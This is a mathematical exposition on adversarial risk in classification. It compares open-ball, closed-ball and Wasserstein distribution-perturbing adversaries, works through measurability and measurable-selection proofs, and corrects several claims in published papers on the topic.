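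The drawback is that an open-ball adversary may have no best move. If the input is at 0, the budget is 1, and the loss rises steadily from 0 at the input to 1 at the point 1, the adversary can push the loss arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. With a hard classifier whose error region starts exactly at 1, the open-ball adversary cannot cause an error at all, while the closed-ball adversary can.

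The distributional model has the same defect with open balls. García Trillos and colleagues point out that this version corresponds to a transport cost that is 0 for moves shorter than $\varepsilon$ and infinite for all others, including moves of exactly $\varepsilon$. This cost is not lower semicontinuous, meaning that the cost of a limiting move can exceed the limit of the costs along the way. Here, moves shorter than $\varepsilon$ have zero cost but can converge to a move of exactly $\varepsilon$, which has infinite cost. Their existence theorem for the distributional model assumes lower semicontinuity, so it applies directly to the 0–∞ cost but not to this variant.

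### The closed expansion

Another way to obtain a Borel set is to keep moves of length $\varepsilon$ and measure the distance to the error region as a whole. Let $d(x,A)$ be the infimum of the distances from $x$ to the points of $A$. The closed expansion of $A$ is

$$\{x:\ d(x,A)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Since $d(x,A)$ is a continuous function of $x$, this set is closed for every $A$. Pydi and Jog call it a simple fix and compare the three expansions on the interval $A=(0,1]$:

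| Expansion of (0, 1] | Result |
|---|---|
| By open balls | (−ε, 1+ε) |
| By closed balls | (−ε, 1+ε] |
| Closed expansion | [−ε, 1+ε] |

The flaw appears at the left end of the interval. The point $-\varepsilon$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from the interval, because the interval has points arbitrarily close to 0. But 0 itself is not in the interval, so every point of the interval is more than $\varepsilon$ away from $-\varepsilon$. An adversary starting at $-\varepsilon$ therefore cannot reach the interval within its budget, but the closed expansion includes $-\varepsilon$ as if it could.

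The excess is arbitrarily small because the closed expansion is the intersection of the open expansions with budgets $\varepsilon+1/n$. For any fixed classifier, the risk under the closed expansion is therefore the limit of the open-ball risks as the budget falls to $\varepsilon$ from above. In Euclidean space, the closed expansion of $A$ is also the closed-ball thickening of the closure of $A$. Using it for every class amounts to treating each point of the decision boundary as an error for the labels on both sides, whichever label the classifier gives that point.

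This makes no difference for most data, but it matters when a positive fraction of the examples is at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, as can happen when the distribution has point masses.

### Upper semicontinuous losses

Another repair keeps the closed balls and the original measures but restricts the loss. The adversarial risk is well defined if the loss is upper semicontinuous and bounded above, a condition that Pydi and Jog credit to another paper by Meunier and co-authors. A function $g$ is upper semicontinuous if the set where $g\ge t$ is closed for every $t$. Its value at a single point may jump above the nearby values, but not below them.

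The proof is short in Euclidean space, because closed balls there are compact. So $g$ reaches its largest value in each closed ball, which gives the adversary a best move at every input, unlike in the open-ball model. It also means that the worst loss at $x$ is at least $t$ exactly when the closed ball around $x$ meets the set where $g\ge t$. That set is closed, and thickening a closed set by closed balls gives a closed set. Hence the worst loss is upper semicontinuous, and in particular Borel.

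The condition is restrictive because it must hold for every label at once. For a hard classifier with the 0–1 loss, the loss for label $i$ is upper semicontinuous exactly when the error region for $i$ is closed, which means that the region receiving label $i$ is open. Euclidean space is connected, so two or more non-empty open regions cannot cover it without overlapping. The only such classifiers that meet the condition are therefore those that give every input the same label.

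Requiring upper semicontinuous losses is only slightly less restrictive for soft classifiers. If every loss $1-f_i$ is upper semicontinuous, then no $f_i$ can jump up at a point. The probabilities sum to 1, so a downward jump in one would force an upward jump in another, and every $f_i$ must therefore be continuous. The condition covers ordinary neural networks with soft outputs, whose risk was already well defined, but excludes the irregular classifiers that caused the problem.

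A hard classifier can satisfy the condition if ties count as errors. Suppose a continuous score $s(x)$ is positive for one label and negative for the other, and the loss is 1 whenever the score is zero or has the wrong sign. Both error regions are then closed. Like the closed expansion, this loss counts either label as an error on the decision boundary. Meunier and colleagues note that several earlier papers use it, but they consider it unsuitable for their own question of whether minimising a more convenient loss also minimises the number of errors.

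### Data with densities

The three expansions of a set differ only on its boundary shell, the points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from the set. In Euclidean space the shell has zero volume, so it does not matter which expansion is used if every class has a density.

Pydi and Jog prove this by showing that the shell is porous, which means that every small ball contains a smaller ball, of a fixed relative size, that misses the shell entirely. Let $x$ be a point of the shell of $A$, and let $r<\varepsilon$. Choose a point $a$ of $A$ whose distance from $x$ is less than $\varepsilon+r/8$, and let $y$ be the point reached by moving from $x$ towards $a$ by $r/2$. Then

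$$\|y-a\|<\varepsilon+\tfrac r8-\tfrac r2=\varepsilon-\tfrac{3r}8.$$

Every point within $r/4$ of $y$ is less than $\varepsilon$ away from $a$, so it is not in the shell. In $d$ dimensions, at least a fraction $4^{-d}$ of the volume of every small ball around each point of the shell therefore lies outside the shell. By Lebesgue's density theorem, a set with positive volume fills nearly all of any sufficiently small ball around almost every one of its points, so the shell has zero volume.

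For any $A$, the thickened set $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ is thus the union of an open set and part of a set of zero volume, so it is Lebesgue measurable, meaning measurable for the completion of ordinary volume. If the class measures have densities, sets of zero volume have no mass, and the open-ball, closed-ball and closed-expansion risks agree for every classifier at every budget.

Without densities, zero volume tells us nothing about mass. Let $V$ be a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that is not Lebesgue measurable, such as the one Giuseppe Vitali constructed in 1905. Place a copy of it in the plane at height $\varepsilon$, and spread the class 1 examples evenly along a parallel line at height 0:

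$$A=\{(v,\varepsilon): v\in V\},\qquad \text{examples at } (x,0),\quad 0\le x\le 1.$$

A classifier gives label 2 to the points of $A$ and label 1 to all others. The closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $(x,0)$ touches the upper line only at $(x,\varepsilon)$, so the adversary can cause an error exactly when $x$ belongs to $V$. The thickened set intersects the data in a copy of $V$, which is not measurable even after completing the measure, so the risk is undefined.

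$A$ is Lebesgue measurable as a subset of the plane because it lies on a line, which has zero area. Its thickening is also Lebesgue measurable, by the argument about the shell. However, the class measure is concentrated on a line, and a Lebesgue measurable subset of the plane can intersect a line in any set, including one that the class measure cannot measure. If the same examples were spread evenly over a strip around the line, however thin, the risk would be well defined.

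This example contradicts part of a theorem by Pydi and Jog. Their Theorem 2 contains two claims about Lebesgue measurable decision regions in Euclidean space. The first, stated without assuming densities, is that the closed-ball risk is well defined. The second, which is correct, is that this risk equals the risk from the closed expansion if the classes have densities. To prove the first claim, Pydi and Jog show that the thickened set is Lebesgue measurable and treat this as sufficient, but it is sufficient only if the class measures assign a mass to every Lebesgue measurable set. Their corresponding lemma for general losses has the same gap.

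The same is true of Pydi and Jog's later theorem that the closed-ball risk of a Lebesgue measurable region equals the risk under a distribution-perturbing adversary. That adversary may move the whole line of examples up by $\varepsilon$ onto the line that contains $A$, and the mass of $A$ is then undefined. In this case the distributional risk is undefined, as is the closed-ball risk. Assuming densities makes the closed-ball risk well defined but not the distributional risk, because the adversary can still move a whole strip of examples onto the line that contains $A$. For Borel regions, Pydi and Jog prove both results correctly without assuming densities.

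García Trillos and colleagues made a related mistake in their May 2023 preprint. They state in Remark 2.8 that the universally measurable sets in Euclidean space are the same as the Lebesgue measurable ones. Every universally measurable set is Lebesgue measurable, because it is measurable for the completion of every finite Borel measure, but the converse is false. The set $A$ is a counterexample in the plane, since it is not measurable for the uniform distribution on its own line. The converse also fails on the real line. The Cantor set has length zero, so all its subsets are Lebesgue measurable, but some are not measurable for the uniform distribution on the Cantor set.

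García Trillos and colleagues removed the remark from the 2024 journal version, where they say only that every universally measurable set in Euclidean space is Lebesgue measurable. Their main theorems concern Borel classifiers and so never depended on the stronger statement.

The set $A$ also shows why, as Awasthi and colleagues warn, completing one measure is not enough if the classifier may be any set measurable for that completion. The examples at height 0 give the upper line no mass, so every subset of that line, including $A$, is measurable for their completed distribution, but the thickening of $A$ is not. Requiring $A$ to be measurable for every finite Borel measure rules this example out.

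Assuming that data have a density is a strong assumption in practice. A finite sample has no density, although its risk is a finite sum and needs no repair. Data confined to a curved surface inside a larger space have no density either. Awasthi and colleagues added the assumption that at least one of the two classes has a density in the corrected version of their existence theorem.

### How far open and closed balls differ

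The models can differ even when each class is a single point. García Trillos and colleagues take two classes, each with mass ½ at one point, and set the budget to half the distance between the points. For example, if class 1 is at 0 and class 2 is at 2, then $\varepsilon=1$. The closed balls around the two points share the point 1, so the adversary can move both examples there and make them indistinguishable, as in the earlier example with four data points. The risk is therefore at least ½. The open balls do not meet, and a threshold at 1 separates them perfectly.

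Suppose that this threshold gives the point 1 itself label 2. The definitions then assign it three different risks:

| Definition | Risk of the threshold at 1 | Lowest risk of any classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Open balls | 0 | 0 |
| Closed balls | ½ | ½ |
| Closed expansion | 1 | ½ |

With closed balls, the example at 0 can reach a point with the wrong label, but the example at 2 cannot, because the point 1 has label 2. The closed expansion counts both as errors, so a classifier that gives every input the same label does better under that definition, with a risk of ½. In this example, the three definitions disagree only when $\varepsilon=1$. Under all three, the threshold has risk 0 when $\varepsilon<1$ and risk 1 when $\varepsilon>1$, where the lowest possible risk is ½.

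In general, the lowest open-ball and closed-ball risks agree for all but at most countably many budgets. The proof by García Trillos and colleagues takes a few lines. Write $R^{\circ}_\varepsilon(f)$ for the open-ball risk and $R_\varepsilon(f)$ for the closed-ball risk on the completed measures. A closed ball contains the open ball of the same radius and lies inside every larger open ball, so for any $\delta>0$,

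$$R^{\circ}_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ R^{\circ}_{\varepsilon+\delta}(f).$$

The inequalities still hold after taking the infimum over all classifiers. The lowest open-ball risk never decreases as the budget grows, so it can jump at only countably many budgets, since each jump skips an interval of values and we can pick a different rational number from each interval. At every other budget, letting $\delta$ shrink to zero shows that the lowest closed-ball risk equals the lowest open-ball risk. The risk from the closed expansion also lies between $R_\varepsilon(f)$ and $R^{\circ}_{\varepsilon+\delta}(f)$, so its lowest value agrees with the other two at these budgets.

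At these budgets, any classifier that is optimal for closed balls is also optimal for open balls, because its open-ball risk is no higher than its closed-ball risk, which is already the lowest possible for both. However, a classifier that is optimal for open balls may not be optimal for closed balls. García Trillos and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write in the journal version that, for almost all budgets, an optimal Borel classifier in one model is optimal in the others. For example, if class 1 is at 0 and class 2 is at 4, each with mass ½, then a threshold at 2 has zero risk in both models for any budget $\varepsilon$ below 2. A threshold at $\varepsilon$, with label 2 at the threshold itself, also has zero open-ball risk, but the closed-ball adversary can move the example at 0 onto the threshold and cause a risk of ½.

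The exceptional budgets depend on the data and, though countable, are not necessarily sparse. For example, the data could consist of pairs of oppositely labelled points on a line, with one pair for each rational number $q$ between 0 and 1. The two points in each pair have equal mass and are $2q$ apart, and the pairs are far from each other. The lowest risks then differ at every rational budget between 0 and 1, although the differences add up to at most ½. A finite sample has only finitely many exceptional budgets, and there are none if every class has a density.

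## Does perturbing the distribution include perturbing each data point?

If we complete the measures, the closed-ball risk of every Borel classifier is well defined, so we can compare it with the risk under a distribution-perturbing adversary. The two risks are equal if the distributional adversary uses the 0–∞ cost and has the same budget. The proof also covers two intermediate adversaries, one who moves each input by a fixed rule and one who moves it at random.

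These adversaries do not change labels and treat each class separately, so the risk is a sum with one term per class, and we can study one term. Let $\mu$ be the measure of class $i$ on a Polish space, and let $g$ be the loss on that class, which is $1-f_i$ for a soft classifier $f$. Assume for now that $g$ is Borel with values between 0 and 1. As before, $S_\varepsilon g(x)$ is the worst loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and $\bar\mu$ is the completion of $\mu$.

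### Four adversaries with the same budget

The pointwise adversary is the closed-ball adversary of the previous section. It causes a loss of

$$R_{\text{point}}=\int S_\varepsilon g\,d\bar\mu .$$

This formula uses only the value of the supremum at each input. It does not require the adversary to have a rule for where to move the input.

The map adversary needs such a rule. It chooses a Borel map $T$ that moves no input farther than $\varepsilon$, and the best it can do is

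$$R_{\text{map}}=\sup_{T}\int g(T(x))\,d\mu(x).$$

The kernel adversary may randomise. A Markov kernel $\kappa$ gives each input $x$ a probability distribution $\kappa_x$ over destinations, and for every Borel set $B$ the probability $\kappa_x(B)$ must be a Borel function of $x$. To respect the budget, $\kappa_x$ must put all its mass in the closed ball around $x$, for almost every $x$. Then

$$R_{\text{ker}}=\sup_{\kappa}\int\!\!\int g(x')\,d\kappa_x(x')\,d\mu(x).$$

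*Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) calls such a family of distributions on closed balls a "random walk". In 2019, Pydi and Jog formally defined a data-perturbing adversary as a kernel adversary, because the pointwise formula has measurability problems and a real adversary might act at random.

The distribution adversary chooses a replacement $\nu$ for $\mu$:

$$R_{\text{dist}}=\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon}\int g\,d\nu .$$

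### Maps, kernels and distributions

A map is a kernel that sends each input to one destination with certainty, so $R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{ker}}$. A kernel turns $\mu$ into the distribution

$$\nu(B)=\int\kappa_x(B)\,d\mu(x).$$

If we record where each piece of mass starts and where it ends, we get a coupling of $\mu$ and $\nu$ in which nothing moves farther than $\varepsilon$. Hence $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$, and the distribution adversary could have chosen this $\nu$ directly. Pydi and Jog state the resulting chain in their 2022 paper:

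$$R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{ker}}\le R_{\text{dist}}.$$

The inequality between kernels and distributions is in fact always an equality, as Pydi and Jog had already proved in 2019. Suppose $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$. As explained earlier, some coupling $\pi$ of $\mu$ and $\nu$ then keeps every move within $\varepsilon$. On a Polish space one can split any coupling by starting point, so that

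$$\pi(A\times B)=\int_A\kappa_x(B)\,d\mu(x)$$

for some kernel $\kappa$. This kernel respects the budget and produces $\nu$. The two adversaries can therefore reach exactly the same distributions, and Pydi and Jog conclude that the data-perturbing adversary is a special case of the distribution-perturbing one. But their data-perturbing adversary is the kernel adversary. The theorem does not mention the pointwise supremum.

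A replacement distribution doesn't specify which input went where. Suppose the budget is 1 and $\mu$ consists of two equal point masses, at 0 and at 1. If the replacement distribution is $\nu=\mu$, the adversary could have done nothing or swapped the two masses. The expected loss is the same either way, because it depends only on where the mass ends up.

Maps can reach fewer distributions than kernels, because a map cannot split the mass at a single point. This makes no difference to the adversary when the classifier is known, as in the earlier example with four data points, but it can matter if the adversary has to commit first. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a budget of 1. Class 1 has mass ½ at the point 0, and class 2 has mass ¼ at −1 and mass ¼ at 1. The learner has only two classifiers. One gives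 label 2 to inputs below −½, the other gives label 2 to inputs above ½, and each gives label 1 to everything else.

The adversary's best move is to send both class 2 lumps to 0, where both classifiers mislabel them. If it sends the whole class 1 lump to 1, the learner picks the classifier that gives label 1 there, and the risk is ½. If it sends half of the lump to −1 and half to 1, each classifier mislabels one of the halves, so the risk is ¾ whichever the learner picks. In the rest of this section, the adversary knows $f$ before it moves.

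### The central identity

It remains to connect these three adversaries with the pointwise one. The claim is that

$$\sup_{W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon}\int g\,d\nu=\int S_\varepsilon g\,d\bar\mu$$

for every Borel loss $g$.

To show that the left side is no larger, take any permitted $\nu$ and a coupling $\pi$ of $\mu$ and $\nu$ with all moves within $\varepsilon$. The function $S_\varepsilon g$ may not be Borel, but it is universally measurable, so there is a Borel function $U$ that is never below $S_\varepsilon g$ and equals it outside a set of $\mu$-mass zero. For almost every pair $(x,x')$ under $\pi$, the point $x'$ is in the closed ball around $x$, and therefore $g(x')\le S_\varepsilon g(x)\le U(x)$. Integrating gives

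$$\int g\,d\nu=\int g(x')\,d\pi(x,x')\le\int U(x)\,d\pi(x,x')=\int U\,d\mu=\int S_\varepsilon g\,d\bar\mu .$$

So no replacement distribution within the budget can beat the pointwise adversary.

To prove the opposite inequality, we construct an attack. By the definition of a supremum, every input has a point within reach whose loss is nearly the worst. But if we pick such a point arbitrarily for each of uncountably many inputs, the resulting rule may not be measurable, and then it would not define a replacement distribution and we could not integrate the loss it causes. A measurable selection theorem gives us a rule that is both measurable and nearly optimal.

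### Selecting a nearly worst point

Start with a simpler task. Given a Borel set $A$, we want a rule that moves every point of the thickened set $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ into $A$ without exceeding the budget. The permitted moves form a Borel set of pairs,

$$\{(x,a): a\in A,\ d(x,a)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

If this set is nonempty, it is a continuous image of the space of sequences of positive integers, by the classical fact used earlier for analytic sets. The continuous map sends each sequence $s$ to a pair $(p(s),q(s))$, where $p(s)$ is the starting point and $q(s)$ is the destination.

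For a given $x$ in the thickened set, several sequences $s$ may have $p(s)=x$. We choose the first in dictionary order by taking the smallest possible first term, then the smallest second term compatible with it, and so on. The sequences with $p(s)=x$ form a closed set because $p$ is continuous, so the sequence we arrive at is one of them. We call it $s_x$ and define $T(x)=q(s_x)$.

To see that $T$ is universally measurable, fix a sequence $t$. The chosen sequence $s_x$ comes before $t$ exactly when $x=p(s)$ for some $s$ before $t$. The sequences before $t$ form an open set, so the inputs $x$ with $s_x$ before $t$ form a continuous image of an open set, which is analytic and therefore universally measurable. We can build every Borel set of sequences from sets of the form "all sequences before $t$" using complements and countable unions, so $T$ is universally measurable.

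Now return to a general loss $g$. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $n$ bands of width $\delta=1/n$, and let $A_k$ be the set where $g>k\delta$. Recall that $S_\varepsilon g$ exceeds $k\delta$ exactly on the thickening of $A_k$. The simpler task therefore gives a rule $T_k$ that moves each of these inputs to a point where the loss is more than $k\delta$. For an input with

$$k\delta<S_\varepsilon g(x)\le(k+1)\delta,$$

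let $T(x)=T_k(x)$. Where $S_\varepsilon g(x)=0$, leave the input in place. The combined rule is universally measurable, respects the budget, and satisfies

$$g(T(x))\ \ge\ S_\varepsilon g(x)-\delta$$

at every input.

Pydi and Jog take the selection theorem from a textbook on stochastic control by Dimitri Bertsekas and Steven Shreve, as do Frank and Niles-Weed. A controller in that setting faces the same difficulty in choosing a nearly optimal action in every state.

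### From a universally measurable map to a Borel one

The rule $T$ may still not be Borel, but we can make it Borel by changing it on a set of mass zero. A Polish space has countably many open sets $U_1,U_2,\dots$ such that every open set is a union of some of them. For each $U_n$, the set of inputs that $T$ sends into $U_n$ differs from a Borel set only inside some Borel set of $\mu$-mass zero. Let $Z$ be the union of these mass-zero sets, which also has mass zero. Define $T'(x)=T(x)$ outside $Z$ and $T'(x)=x$ inside $Z$. Then $T'$ is a Borel map and never exceeds the budget.

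Frank and Niles-Weed do this step one coordinate at a time and remark that their lemma relies heavily on the inputs being vectors in $\mathbb R^d$. The argument with a countable family of open sets works in any Polish space.

Let $\nu$ be the distribution that results from applying $T'$ to $\mu$, so that $\nu(B)$ is the $\mu$-mass of the inputs that $T'$ sends into $B$. Pairing each $x$ with $T'(x)$ gives a coupling in which all moves are within $\varepsilon$, so $\nu$ is a permitted replacement. Its loss is

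$$\int g\,d\nu=\int g(T'(x))\,d\mu(x)\ \ge\ \int S_\varepsilon g\,d\bar\mu-\delta\,\mu(\mathcal X).$$

Letting $\delta$ shrink to zero proves the identity. It also proves slightly more, because the attack is a map:

$$R_{\text{point}}\le R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{ker}}\le R_{\text{dist}}\le R_{\text{point}}.$$

All four risks are therefore equal. The adversary chooses a replacement for each class independently, so we can add up the classes. For every Borel soft classifier $f$ and every budget,

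$$\sup\bigl\{R(f,\tilde\mu): W_\infty(\mu_i,\tilde\mu_i)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all } i\bigr\}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\int_{\mathcal X}\ \sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\bigl(1-f_i(x')\bigr)\,d\bar\mu_i(x).$$

The loss need not be bounded by 1. Cross-entropy, for example, can be arbitrarily large, but we can cap it at a number $m$, apply the identity, and let $m$ grow. García Trillos and García Trillos sketch both halves of the argument for general losses. They set measurability aside, but caution that the map from each input to its worst point may not be Borel. The proof above avoids this problem by using nearly worst points and ignoring a set of mass zero.

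### The interchangeability principle

In robust optimisation, moving a supremum through an integral is called the interchangeability principle. It concerns a function $\varphi(x,x')$ of two points, which here is $g(x')$ when $x'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and $-\infty$ otherwise, so its supremum over $x'$ is $S_\varepsilon g(x)$. According to *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023), the principle holds for every measurable function on a Polish space. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) proves a version in the same way as above, using measurable projection for the supremum and measurable selection for the nearly worst points.

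*A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) shows that the interchangeability principle holds exactly when projections of measurable sets are measurable for the completed measure and a weak form of measurable selection also holds. Any general proof of the principle must therefore establish both conditions in some form.

### What each side needs in order to be defined

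Every term in the distributional formula is the integral of a Borel function against a Borel measure, and the supremum is taken over the resulting numbers. So, unlike the pointwise formula, the distributional formula doesn't require a completed measure.

The distributional formula still works in the cylinder example. There, the class 1 examples lie evenly along the axis, and the adversary can reach the error region $A$ only from axis points whose first coordinate is in the non-Borel set $N$. Selection assigns to each such point an angle at which $A$ has a point directly above it, and the adversary moves the example to that point in $A$.

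No Borel map $T$ sends exactly the points within reach of $A$ into $A$, because the set of inputs that $T$ sends into $A$ would then be $N$, which is not Borel. Every Borel attack therefore misses some vulnerable examples, but a well-chosen one misses only a set of length zero. Its replacement distribution gives $A$ a mass equal to the length of $N$ times the mass of class 1, which is also the mass the completed measure assigns to the vulnerable examples. So when Pydi and Jog state that a measurable map sends exactly the points of $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ into $A$, "measurable" has to mean universally measurable.

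In a 2023 preprint, García Trillos and colleagues observe that earlier work on binary classification related the two models only after extending the distribution-perturbing model to universally measurable sets, and they question whether this extension is necessary. The extension is unnecessary for Borel classifiers, because the replacement $\nu$ in the proof is a Borel measure. Frank and Niles-Weed's lemma already considers only Borel replacements.

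The distributional model thus has a simpler definition, and it requires the theory of analytic sets only when one relates that definition to perturbations of individual inputs. Anyone who interprets the distributional risk as the damage done by an adversary who moves each input to its worst point relies on the selection theorem.

### Published conditions for equality

In 2021, Meunier and colleagues proved the identity for bounded, upper semicontinuous losses on spaces where closed balls are compact. They said this settled a question that Pydi and Jog's kernel model had left open because of measurability. Pydi and Jog then covered all Borel decision regions, and all non-negative upper semi-analytic losses, on any Polish space. Frank and Niles-Weed gave the version for Borel functions on Euclidean space and used it to prove minimax theorems for losses other than the 0–1 loss. *Adversarial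 Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) builds on those theorems.

Pydi and Jog collect their conditions in two tables, one for the 0–1 loss with two classes and one for general losses. The table below compares their main entries with what the proof above gives.

| Loss | Risks equal in their tables | What the proof gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 loss, Borel decision region | pointwise, map, distribution | all four, and a map attains the maximum |
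| Upper semi-analytic | pointwise, distribution | all four |
| Upper semicontinuous | all four | all four, and a map attains the maximum if closed balls are compact |
| 0–1 loss in Euclidean space, classes with densities | pointwise, map, distribution, closed expansion | all four and the closed expansion, if the region is Borel |

For general losses, their tables include maps and kernels only when the loss is upper semicontinuous, a stronger condition than necessary. Their proof for upper semi-analytic losses constructs a map that comes within $\delta$ of the pointwise risk, which is enough to make all four risks equal. However, an upper semi-analytic loss may not be Borel, in which case the replacement measures on the distributional side must also be completed.

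Upper semicontinuity also ensures that some attack attains the maximum. Without it, there may be no such attack. For example, suppose all the mass is at 0, the budget is 1, and the loss is $x$ for $0\le x<1$ and zero elsewhere. Moving the mass towards 1 brings the average loss arbitrarily close to 1, but no replacement distribution reaches 1. Hard classifiers do not have this problem because their loss takes only the values 0 and 1. Any point whose loss is within ½ of the maximum therefore attains it, so the selection theorem with $\delta=½$ gives an optimal attack.

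Assuming that closed balls are compact, Meunier and colleagues also describe all the optimal attacks for bounded, upper semicontinuous losses. A replacement is optimal exactly when some coupling within the budget moves almost every example to a point that maximizes the loss over the ball around that example. Pydi and Jog state that the maximum is attained on every Polish space, but their proof treats closed balls as compact, and the statement is false without that assumption. For example, let the inputs be the positive integers, with distance 1 between any two, and let the loss at $n$ be $1-1/n$. This space is Polish and the loss is continuous. With a budget of 1, the adversary can reach every integer, so the supremum is 1, but no integer has a loss of 1. The equality of the four risks still holds.

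In some models, a Borel map sends each example to an exact worst-case point. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves this for a model in which the adversary can choose any point in a Euclidean space as the altered example, and does so by maximising a function of the original and altered examples. Applying the map to the data gives a distribution that solves the distributional form of the adversary's problem.

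The tables of Pydi and Jog also contain entries for decision regions and losses that are only Lebesgue measurable. These entries fail for the reasons given in the previous section, even when the classes have densities. Allowing only replacements that have densities would not help. If the error region is a line in the plane, all such replacements give it zero mass, but the pointwise adversary can move points onto it from a strip of positive area.

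### What "encompasses" means

García Trillos and colleagues claim that the distributional form encompasses the data-perturbing one, and the identity makes this claim precise for the closed-ball model. With the 0–∞ cost, the distributional risk of every Borel classifier equals its closed-ball risk on the completed measures, at every budget. The two models therefore have the same lowest risk, and a Borel classifier is optimal in one exactly when it is optimal in the other.

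This is more than García Trillos and colleagues state in their 2023 theorem, where they show that some Borel classifier is optimal for both models. They prove it differently, using a companion optimisation problem. Their result also establishes that an optimal Borel classifier exists, which the identity cannot show because it only compares a given classifier's risks under the two models.

The distributional optimum equals the open-ball optimum at all but countably many budgets, by the comparison of open and closed balls in the previous section. At these budgets, every classifier that is optimal in the distributional model is also optimal for open balls. At the countably many others, the distributional optimum equals only the closed-ball optimum. The distributional model also differs from the closed expansion, which can assign a higher risk when the classes lack densities.

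Nor does the distributional form repair badly chosen perturbation sets. Suppose the adversary may move $x$ to any point of a non-empty set $\mathcal U(x)$. The proof of the identity still works if the permitted pairs,

$$\{(x,x'):x'\in\mathcal U(x)\},$$

form a Borel set, with the replacement distributions restricted to those reachable by a coupling on these pairs. In the threshold example of Ashtiani and colleagues, the permitted pairs do not form a Borel set, because the rule depends on a non-Borel set of inputs. The matching transport cost, zero for permitted moves and infinite for others, is then not a Borel function, so its integral over a coupling may be undefined. The irregularity has moved from the worst loss to the cost.

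For closed balls, the ∞-Wasserstein limit is also the only one of its kind that works for all losses. Frank and Niles-Weed prove a converse to the identity in Euclidean space:

$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf\Bigl\{\varepsilon\ge0:\ \int h\,d\nu\le\int S_\varepsilon h\,d\mu\ \text{ for all bounded continuous } h\Bigr\},$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ have the same total mass. Suppose $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)>\varepsilon$. A theorem of Volker Strassen then gives a closed set $A$ with $\nu(A)>\mu(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})$, so $\nu$ puts more mass in $A$ than $\mu$ has within reach of it. Now take a continuous function $h$ that is 1 on $A$ and falls to 0 very close to it. If it falls quickly enough, the average of $h$ under $\nu$ is greater than the average of $S_\varepsilon h$ under $\mu$.

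The function $h$ takes values between 0 and 1, so it is the loss of some continuous soft classifier on this class. If the distribution adversary could use even one replacement farther than $\varepsilon$ from $\mu$, it would do strictly more damage to that classifier than an adversary who moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$.

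## When do the two adversaries give different risks?

The two risks are equal when the distribution-perturbing adversary must stay within ∞-Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of the original distribution. Other measures of how far the distribution has moved give different risks. Limiting the average distance inputs move makes the distribution-perturbing adversary stronger than the data-perturbing one, while penalizing each move can make it weaker. Limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence prevents the adversary from moving inputs at all.

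### Limits on the average move

For a finite $p\ge1$, the $p$-Wasserstein distance averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved:

$$W_p(\mu,\tilde\mu)=\Bigl(\inf_{\pi}\int d(z,\tilde z)^p\,d\pi(z,\tilde z)\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

Here $z$ is a labelled example, and examples with different labels are again infinitely far apart. If a plan moves nothing farther than $\varepsilon$, the average of the $p$-th power of the distance moved is at most $\varepsilon^p$. The $W_p$ adversary can therefore use every replacement distribution that the $W_\infty$ adversary can, and others. Pydi and Jog conclude that, for every classifier, the risk under the $W_p$ adversary is at least as high as the risk under a data-perturbing adversary with the same budget.

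The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on clean data, every input is 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the budget is 0.1. The data-perturbing adversary cannot cause any errors. A $W_1$ adversary can leave 80% of the mass in place and move the other 20% to the boundary, because the average distance moved is then $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. For a $W_p$ adversary, moving a fraction $m$ to the boundary uses $m\times0.5^p$ of a budget of $0.1^p$, so the adversary can cause errors on a fraction $0.2^p$ of the examples. This is 4% for $W_2$ and 0.8% for $W_3$.

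The distribution-perturbing adversary's risk can also depend on whether the classes share a budget. Pydi and Jog give each class its own limit, whereas *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) sets one limit for the whole distribution. Suppose the classes are equally common, with every example in one class 0.5 from the boundary and every example in the other 5 away. With a shared $W_1$ budget of 0.1, the adversary uses all of it on the nearer class and again causes errors on 20% of all examples. With separate budgets of 0.1, it causes errors on 20% of the nearer class and 2% of the farther one, or 11% overall. Under $W_\infty$ the two conventions give the same risk, because the limit applies to each example separately.

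An adversary called "Wasserstein" can be data-perturbing rather than distribution-perturbing. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* uses the distance to measure how much pixel mass moves within a single image, and how far. Its adversary is data-perturbing because it changes each image separately.

### The dual problem

Searching over all distributions in a $W_p$ ball looks difficult, but duality reduces it to a search for one number. Let $D$ be the distance from a random example to the region where a hard classifier $f$ gives a wrong label, with $D=0$ if $f$ already errs. Then

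$$\sup_{W_p(\mu,\tilde\mu)\le\varepsilon}R(f,\tilde\mu)=\inf_{t>0}\Bigl\{t\varepsilon^p+\mathbb E\bigl[\max(0,\,1-tD^p)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The multiplier $t$ sets the penalty for movement. If a move of length $s$ causes an error, then $s\ge D$, so the resulting loss of 1 is at most $\max(0,1-tD^p)+ts^p$. Averaging this bound over any plan within the budget shows that the left side cannot exceed the right side for any $t$. In the example above, $t=2^p$ makes the expectation zero and gives a bound of $0.2^p$, which the adversary achieves.

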